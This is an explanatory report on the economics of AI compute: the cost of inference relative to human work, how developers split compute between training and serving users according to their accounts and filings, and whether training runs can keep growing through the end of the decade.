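Ord used METR's data to make a comparison of this kind. For tasks that take a person about 45 minutes, GPT-5 cost roughly $13 per hour of human work. For two-hour tasks, it cost about $120 per hour, the same as a human engineer. The longer task took 2.7 times as much human time but cost about 25 times as much with GPT-5. By Redwood Research's measure, the larger task accounts for a factor of 2.7 in that increase, and the remaining factor of nine is extra inference relative to human cost.

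That calculation concerns one model working close to its limit. A newer model might do the two-hour task for much less. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from new models handling longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost. It makes an exception for results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more inference relative to human cost. But Ord found that models capable of longer tasks tended to cost more per hour of human work, which suggests that some progress came from greater spending.

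Neither side has strong evidence. Redwood Research illustrated its argument with invented data. Ord read costs from a chart of a few models, found only a weak correlation, and warned that the figures for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem combined a better model with far more inference. The company started the project after seeing a sharp improvement in a model it was still training. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes run used around 180 times as many agent-hours. OpenAI also gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution, so the inference used on the first problem made the second easier.

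### Training on the results of inference

The extra inference may be temporary, because developers can train later models to get the same results with fewer tokens. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models at about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used around 43 million tokens to reach that score over the whole test. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. The ratio for a task of fixed difficulty can therefore rise again within months.

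The savings vary by subject. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens on problems they could solve on four of six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The range of problems that newer models could solve grew more consistently than their token use fell. As tasks come to need less inference, developers and users can move on to harder ones that again need a lot of it.

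Ord described one way to turn inference into training in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used this method:

1. A neural network estimates which moves a strong player would choose and who is likely to win.
2. Two copies of the network play 25,000 games, each running the network thousands of times to search ahead before it moves. The search makes them stronger players, but much more expensive to run.
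3. The developers train the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games.
4. The improved network starts the next round of games.

After each round, the network can choose well with less search, because it has learned some of what the search found. Language model developers can do something similar by having a model use a lot of compute on difficult problems, keeping the best solutions, and training a new model on them.

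This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the solutions. It also cannot remove the tokens needed for the output itself. A model may learn to solve an equation in one token, but it still has to write every line of a large program.

### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to separate, because much of its compute goes into running the model. Generating an attempt takes 2N FLOP per token, and learning from it takes another 6N. Since 2N of that 6N is a second forward pass, forward passes make up half of the 8N total.

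Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of compute. If chips again reach 40% of their peak speed when training and 4% when generating, generation takes 77% of chip time. The share is higher if the developer discards many of the attempts without training on them.

Longer tasks also increase the compute needed for reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a model on K attempts of n tokens each, reinforcement learning takes 8N × K × n FLOP, while using the model on one task of the same length takes 2N × n. The ratio is therefore 4K, regardless of task length. With 10 million training attempts, reinforcement learning alone would keep the per-task ratio above 40 million. The ratio can fall much lower only if people use the model on tasks far longer than those it trained on.

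The Navier–Stokes run must have been such a task if the model had 30 trillion tokens of pre-training. Around 170 training attempts of that size would have taken as much compute as all of the pre-training, so OpenAI could hardly have trained the model on thousands of them. Earlier reasoning models improved with more inference only up to the largest amount they had used on a task in training, but some newer ones keep improving far beyond it. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) calls this ability "compute extrapolation". Tillman expects better handling of long contexts and larger teams of agents to extend the range further.

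## Do developers spend more compute on training or on serving users?

The leading developers spend more on compute for research and development (R&D) than for serving users. But most R&D compute goes to experiments, data generation and other work outside the final training runs of released models. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on R&D compute as on serving users, but it spent nearly four times as much on serving users as on final training runs.

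### Why the two might be similar

Ege Erdil argued in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. He began by comparing OpenAI's usage with the compute for a training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were typically trained on around 10 trillion tokens, so by the 3D formula, one training run took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. The comparison is crude because it treats all of OpenAI's models as equally large, but there was no obvious reason for the two numbers to be close.

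Erdil's explanation is that each kind of compute can replace the other. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to serve it. If ten times as much training compute would make the model good enough to do the same work with a tenth of the inference compute, the developer could use 10 zettaFLOP for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A developer that had started with 100 for training and 1 for inference could save just as much by reducing training compute to 10 and increasing inference compute to 10.

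The exchange rate need not be one for one. Suppose that b orders of magnitude of training compute replace a orders of magnitude of inference compute. Let T be the training compute and I the inference compute over the model's whole life. If the developer moves t steps along the equal-performance curve, its total becomes:

total compute = T × 10^(bt) + I × 10^(−at)

A positive t means more training and less inference, and a negative t means the reverse. If T and I are already the cheapest split, no small step in either direction can lower the total, so its slope at t = 0 must be zero. The slope there is ln 10 × (bT − aI), which gives:

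bT = aI

Training's share of the total is then a/(a + b), and inference's is b/(a + b). Both terms are convex in t, so this split minimizes the total.

The condition makes sense for small changes. If a = 2 and b = 1, adding 1% to training compute saves about 2% of inference compute. The developer gains as long as 1% of T is less than 2% of I, and it stops gaining when T is twice I.

Erdil illustrates this case with a developer that divides 300 zettaFLOP equally between training and inference. Raising training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting inference compute by 0.2 leaves performance unchanged and reduces the total to 283 zettaFLOP. Training then has almost twice as much compute as inference, so another such trade would not reduce the total further. If the developer started with 200 zettaFLOP on training and 100 on inference, the same step would raise the total to 315, and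 the opposite step would raise it to 317.

An exchange rate of 1.4 (a = 1.4, b = 1) gives training 58% of the compute. Villalobos and Atkinson report a rate close to this for repeated sampling when answers are hard to check. Across tasks and techniques, researchers have measured rates from about 0.3 to 2.7, which would put training's share between 23% and 73%. One kind of compute would be more than ten times the other only if the rate were below 0.1 or above 10.

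Moderate departures from the rule add little to total compute. At an exchange rate of 1, a developer that uses twice as much compute on training as on inference needs only 6% more in total than one that divides it equally. A threefold imbalance requires 15% more and a tenfold imbalance 74% more. Developers thus have a strong reason to avoid extreme splits but little reason to correct moderate ones, so the theory can't predict much more than the ratio's order of magnitude.

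The same proof works in dollars if the price of each kind of compute is fixed. If a FLOP of inference takes ten times as much chip time as a FLOP of training, a developer that minimises cost at an exchange rate of 1 will spend the same amount of money on each but perform ten times as many FLOP in training as in inference.

Erdil thought the conclusion would most plausibly fail if developers ran out of ways to trade one kind of compute for the other. For example, a developer might still spend most of its compute on inference after making its model as small as it could. New techniques could, however, extend the range over which such trades are possible. Erdil gave less weight to some other complications: inference may face tighter memory limits than training, compute bought later is cheaper, and developers have to guess, before training a model, how much people will use it.

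The theory is also hard to compare with company accounts, because it covers one model over its whole life, while accounts cover everything a company does in one year. A fast-growing developer should appear to favour training in any given year even if it follows Erdil's rule exactly. Suppose a developer trains each model in one year and serves it in the next, with equal compute for both, and triples its compute every year. In any year, the model in training takes three times as much compute as the model in use, so training takes 75% of that year's compute.

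### Evidence from before ChatGPT

In its 2018 analysis of training compute, OpenAI remarked that most neural-network compute still went to inference, but it gave no figure or source. The remark supported an argument that training runs could keep growing, because the largest ones used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars. Companies could switch some of their inference chips to training or afford to buy many more.

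*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports Google's measurements of its machine learning energy use during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. In all three years, inference took roughly 60% of the energy and training took 40%. Training here included research and development as well as the final runs.

Almost all the training ran on TPUs and graphics chips, where Google could tell it apart from inference. Some inference ran on ordinary processors, and Patterson and colleagues estimated its energy use from the time those processors spent running machine-learning software. They thought this estimate was probably too high because other programs use some of the same software.

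The 60% figure measures energy, which is a poor guide to FLOP. Machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of the FLOP at Google but only 10% to 15% of the company's energy use. Ordinary processors need more energy per FLOP than specialised chips, so inference probably had a smaller share of Google's machine-learning FLOP than of its machine-learning energy use. The figure is still good evidence that neither training nor inference used far more compute than the other at a company that had been running machine learning in its products for years. We can infer little from it about developers whose main business is selling access to large language models.

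### What developers' accounts show

For those developers, the best evidence comes from financial records. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's total cloud bill that year at $6.8 billion, which leaves about $1.8 billion for serving users.

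For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers, which implies that serving them cost $2.7 billion. The two costs add up to the $6.8 billion reported for Anthropic's cloud bill that year. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their own figures before they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

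| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

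Z.ai is the only company in the table for which the two differ by more than a factor of ten. It had few customers, with revenue of $27 million in six months. Z.ai and MiniMax also release models that anyone can download. When other companies run them on their own chips, the cost does not appear in the developers' accounts.

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates from press reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. The company's cloud bill that year was $16.3 billion. If the split is right, OpenAI's spending on serving users more than quadrupled in a year, while its R&D compute grew by about 60%.

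Leaked accounts suggest a smaller shift. The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited statements in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. R&D cost $7.8 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, while cost of revenue, the cost of serving customers, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. R&D therefore fell from 75% to 72% of the two combined. These percentages overstate R&D's share of compute because R&D includes all research expenses, such as pay, but they don't show that spending on serving users had caught up.

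The same documents list what OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of compute. In 2025 it paid $10.6 billion under R&D and $6.0 billion under cost of revenue, so R&D made up 64% of the two combined. Payments to Microsoft under all headings came to $17.2 billion, which is more than Epoch AI's figure of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's whole cloud bill, so the two figures must cover different things. R&D probably took between half and two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but the split is not public.

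### Anthropic's share-sale filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026 before a planned sale of shares to the public, is the most detailed account of any leading developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to estimate how Anthropic divided its spending on compute and infrastructure.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
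|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The figure for paying customers is an upper limit because it is Anthropic's entire cost of revenue, some of which may have been for things other than compute. The true share for the first half of 2026 could be well below 27%, and the fall from 2025 could be somewhat larger or smaller than the table shows.

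Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, while the cost of serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold. For each dollar it spent serving them, Anthropic earned $1.14 in revenue in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. Serving customers took a smaller share of compute because R&D and internal use grew faster, by almost fivefold.

Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. Anthropic wrote in the filing that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't quickly add much when demand jumps. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), revenue from April to June was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high. Anthropic would have served more customers if it had had more chips, so the 27% understates customer demand.

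A shortage does not fully explain the split, though. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool for all types of work. It could have moved some from research to customers who were ready to pay, but evidently thought research was worth more. Serving all users would have had to take about twice as much compute to match everything else.

Anthropic updated the filing on November 2 with results for July to September. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in those three months, more than in the previous six months combined. About $5 billion of this paid for capacity under short-term contracts, which the company described as much more expensive than its multi-year agreements. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts the nine-month total at $18.8 billion,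 just over half of all operating expenses.

Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has already arranged, so the serving share may well have risen in the third quarter. If customers used all of the short-term capacity, serving them accounted for at least half of the quarter's compute bill. But the chips are interchangeable, and the extra capacity could equally have let Anthropic keep other chips on research.

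The high price also makes dollars a worse measure of compute than usual. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour as other capacity and made up half of the bill, it would have provided only a third of the chip time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this spending to the company's return to an operating loss after a second-quarter profit of $974 million.

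R&D's share of compute seems to have fallen at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, slightly or sharply depending on the source, and risen at Anthropic between early 2025 and early 2026. Two companies over different periods are too few to establish an industry trend, but the increase at Anthropic counts against the common assumption that serving users must take a growing share of a developer's compute as its products become popular.

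### Counting only the final training runs

People who ask about the cost of training often mean the run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu estimated how much of each company's R&D compute spending went to such runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they started with the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

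Denain and Wu assumed chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% of that speed, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of Kimi K2's, would take 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. They did not know the exact speeds and prices, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. They also matched each period of spending to models released about three months later, since developers pay for the compute before a model comes out.

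Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The table combines these percentages with the spending figures above. The periods do not match exactly for the two Chinese companies, so their last two rows are approximate.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
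|---|---|---|---|
| Training's share of compute, counting all R&D | 74% | 79% | 95% |
| Training's share of compute, counting final runs only | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Serving bill divided by final runs | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

If only final runs count as training, OpenAI spent less on training (about $500 million) than on serving users ($1.8 billion), which reverses the result under the broader definition. By the same narrower definition, MiniMax spent nearly equal amounts on the two. Z.ai spent more on training under either definition.

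The MiniMax figure is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs was for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, final runs would be about 12% of its R&D compute spending, but that is probably too low because the calculation removes those models' final runs and still counts the experiments behind them.

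Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the leaders can skip some experiments by copying what has already worked, and so use a larger share of their R&D compute for final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu concluded that three companies were too few to tell.

Final runs would make up a larger share if compute were measured in FLOP instead of dollars. Chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers fix errors or wait for the next test, whereas developers plan final runs to keep every chip busy. If chips performed twice as many FLOP per dollar in OpenAI's final runs as in the rest of its R&D, those runs would account for about 18% of its R&D FLOP.

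The difference in definition also helps explain why some estimates of inference's share are much higher. Xataka (2026) mentions analyses that put inference at 80% to 90% of what an AI system costs over its life. OpenAI's 2024 share would be 79%, close to the bottom of that range, if training included only final runs, and 26% if it included all R&D.

These numbers are a weak test of Erdil's rule. If OpenAI had chosen the cheapest split in 2024, the ratio of training to inference would equal the exchange rate. That rate would be 2.8 if training means all R&D, and about 0.27 if it means only final runs. Both are at the edges of the range researchers have measured. OpenAI was also growing quickly, so R&D would have looked large in any single year even with equal spending on R&D and inference over each model's life.

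The rule may also not apply to experiments. Erdil's argument is about improving one model by training it with more compute. An experiment can reveal a method that reduces the compute needed to train and run every later model, and the tradeoff between training and inference does not determine how many experiments are worth running. The final run is therefore the closer match to T in the formula. If T covers only the final run, OpenAI used less training compute than would be optimal at a rate of 1, though still within a factor of four of its inference compute.

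### Free users, internal use and cloud partners

Accounts also differ in what they count as serving users. Anthropic's cost of revenue covers only paying customers. Adding free users raises the share of its compute spent on users to at most 34% in the first half of 2026, compared with 49% a year earlier. The adjustment is modest for Anthropic but could matter more for a company with a larger proportion of free users.

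Internal use is harder to classify. When Anthropic's employees run Claude, the filing counts the cost as R&D, although the chips do the same work as they would for a customer. By purpose, using Claude to write training software is R&D, while using it to draft a sales letter is closer to ordinary inference. The 66% in the table is a minimum for everything other than serving outside users. It is not an upper limit on training or research, because Anthropic does not publish how much of each kind of internal use it does.

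Reinforcement learning complicates the split further. Suppose that half of Anthropic's $5.93 billion went to reinforcement learning, and that generating attempts took 77% of the chip time, as in the earlier example. Anthropic would then have spent $2.3 billion generating text for training. Running models, whether for training or for paying and free users, would have taken up to 59% of its compute bill, even though serving users took at most 34%. The one-half share is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why a chip designer who wants to know how much of the work is generation could reach a different answer from an investor reading the same accounts.

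Finally, OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud companies differently. Epoch AI explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the compute. That compute was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only a fifth of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft paid for the compute.

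OpenAI's accounts therefore leave out some of the inference done with its models. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft used up to 25% as much compute for this inference as OpenAI had in total. If Microsoft used that much, and OpenAI used half of its own compute for inference in 2025, including Microsoft's compute would raise inference from 50% to 60% of the total. Microsoft's compute should be included when judging how much people use OpenAI's models, but not when judging how a company divides its own chips, because OpenAI could not have moved it to research.

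### Compute outside the leading developers

The leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute, so their accounts do not show the worldwide split between training and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. By then, Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million, and Google and Amazon also make their own chips.

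Other organisations, including companies that run models without training large ones, therefore had more than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta also use a great deal of AI compute for advertising and other established products, a use Epoch AI tried to exclude. Much of this work is inference, so serving users probably takes a larger share of compute worldwide than it does at the leading developers. According to Xataka, the research firm Gartner expects inference to take 55% of spending on AI cloud infrastructure in 2026. That category covers only rented services and, at about $42 billion, is smaller than OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year.

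## Will training budgets keep growing?

The largest training runs will probably keep growing fast until about 2028, because a leading developer still uses only a small share of its chips on any one run. After that, the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020 will be much harder to sustain, because it is nearly twice the growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips.

### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. That is slightly faster than the 4.3-fold a year that Sevilla and colleagues found for milestone systems between 2010 and 2022. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

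Epoch AI calculates the trend from models that were among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers often don't report training compute, so many of the figures are estimates. In one search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as high on benchmarks as models already known to be that large. Benchmark scores have become weaker evidence of training compute since reasoning models appeared, because a model can now score well with much less pre-training.

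The evidence for the trend is weakest for its last two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed models after early 2025. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. The first model Epoch AI estimated to exceed that level was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. At fivefold annual growth from that level, the largest models of December 2026 would have taken at least 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

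The fivefold trend doesn't describe the typical leading model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The models with the most training compute were often not the best. A few models are much larger, such as Claude Mythos 5, which Nesov estimated used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

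### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

Epoch AI explains this with a rough calculation, which assumes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. The new reasoning methods could achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, so $20 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training would be enough. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a much cheaper run.

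OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. That would have taken more experiments, more high-quality training problems and more time, because a larger model is slower to work through each practice task. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. GPT-5 is an exception only in the compute used for its final training run. Including experiments, it probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

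Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that training compute would start growing again with GPT-6, which would take more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It based this on the growth of compute for reinforcement learning, which one estimate put at tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and any further increase would need a much larger total budget.

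The forecast was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that the run took 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour.

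OpenAI has not published the number of operations. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they performed 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days or 10²⁷ in 120. The true figure could be lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, or higher, if OpenAI used faster, less precise arithmetic.

GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. GPT-6, three and a half years later, took 40 to 50 times as much, which is growth of about threefold a year. Had growth matched the trend of fivefold a year, GPT-6 would have taken 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth at OpenAI has resumed, but its flagship models have not caught up with the trend. This comparison covers only two models from one company, and the figure for GPT-6 is a rough estimate.

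OpenAI's figures on pre-training quality show a similar pattern. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5. It then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and further in an unreleased model. Better data and methods also lower the loss, so the curve can't be used to calculate training compute. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

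### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Growth in training compute comes from using more chips, using better ones and running them for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs grew 1.4-fold a year after 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold growth in cost by 1.4 leaves 2.5-fold growth in what developers spend per day of training. Each dollar spent on chips has also bought 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the three gives:

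1.4 × 2.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

The periods don't match exactly, but the product of the factors is close to the measured fivefold growth. If budgets and run lengths both stopped growing, only the last factor would remain, and training compute would take four years to grow as much as it has recently grown in one.

Run length has a natural limit, because a developer that starts a run early commits itself to older chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and starts training S years before it. A longer run does more computation, but a later start would have allowed better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve 1.35-fold a year per dollar and algorithms threefold, or about 4.05-fold together. What the run achieves is then proportional to:

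S × 4.05^(−S)

This is highest when S = 1/ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If training runs keep lengthening on trend, frontier models would reach that limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

GPT-6 reportedly trained for 90 to 120 days, so a run could be two to three times as long before reaching the limit. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, OpenAI would reach that limit between late 2028 and late 2029. Faster progress would lower the limit, because developers would gain more by waiting to start a run. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best run would last less than six months.

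### Money

GPT-6's training run cost 1% to 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. At 3.5-fold growth a year, an equivalent run in September 2030 would cost $75 billion to $150 billion. OpenAI could afford the next few increases by moving chips from other work, but it would need far more revenue or investment for the later ones.

The industry as a whole faces the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. OpenAI has quadrupled its compute each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once the leading developers use most of those chips, fourfold growth would require the industry to quadruple its output of computing power each year. Because the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold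 a year, capital spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Companies that spent the same amount every year would still add chips to those they already had, and the new chips would be better.

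### Power and construction

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates how large a training run physical constraints would allow. It finds that a single data-centre campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming a run lasts two to nine months. Given all the constraints, it concludes that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip manufacturing.

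Epoch AI considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP likely to be feasible. That is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about 200 times that of GPT-6. To reach it by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow 3.4-fold a year from GPT-6. Fivefold annual growth would lead to 10³⁰ FLOP, five times Epoch AI's figure. The forecast concerns what companies could build, which may be more than they choose to pay for.

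Sites already under construction are large enough for the next two years. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have room for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, so a four-month run there would use 18 times as much compute as GPT-6's. It would finish in spring 2028, slightly ahead of fivefold growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 chips online after GPT-6, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Infobae calculates that the chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts.

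However, larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
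| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to construction time. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times as much money at once, because they want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Longer construction delays that evidence too. Epoch AI calculated that this would postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. It still thought that training runs could grow fivefold a year for one or two more years if developers used a larger share of their chips for training.

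So far construction has gone faster than that analysis assumed. It dated Meta's Hyperion site to late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the calculation, and has since roughly tripled in a year. The argument about lead times may still be right, but these figures do not yet show the slowdown it predicted.

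### When one run would use too much of the world's compute

Training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. GPT-6's share of that supply is a starting point for estimating when they will reach the limit. The model was trained on 100,000 chips with the combined capacity of about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, which would have grown to about 26 million by mid-2026. The run therefore used about 1% of the world's AI compute while it lasted.

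The answer depends on how fast the world's compute is growing, and Epoch AI has several figures for this. The total stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in a more recent 12-month period. The capacity sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The capacity to run agents grew faster still, but raw arithmetic is the better guide to training. With fivefold growth in the run and 2.6-fold growth in the stock, the run's share after t years is:

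1% × (5/2.6)^t ≈ 1% × 1.92^t

OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also has to serve users and run experiments, so suppose it could give at most a third of its chips to a single training run.

| Share of world AI compute in one run | Date reached |
|---|---|
| 4%, a third of OpenAI's share | August 2028 |
| 12%, all of OpenAI's share | spring 2030 |
| 100% | mid-2033 |

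OpenAI could postpone each of the first two dates by about a year if it doubled its share of the world's chips. Lengthening the training run to nearly nine months would postpone them by another 14 to 20 months. With both changes, fivefold growth could last until around the end of 2030. But other developers are also trying to get more chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

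The dates are also based on training runs growing fivefold a year from now on. If runs instead keep growing threefold a year, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-6, a run's share of world compute will rise by only 15% a year, and chip supply will not force a slowdown before the mid-2030s.

### Text and reinforcement learning

A shortage of text would make extra pre-training less useful before making it impossible. If training compute grows fivefold each year, the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues calls for 2.2 times as much text each year. Training on the same text four times would cover less than two years of growth at that rate. After that, a developer would have more reason to put extra compute into reinforcement learning.

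Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute, but its growth will slow once it uses as much as pre-training. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, and no developer can expand its clusters nearly that fast. Epoch AI also names a shortage of training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, as a possible limit. A developer can spend compute on repeated attempts at old tasks, but it needs new ones to keep making worthwhile gains.

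### Deliberate limits

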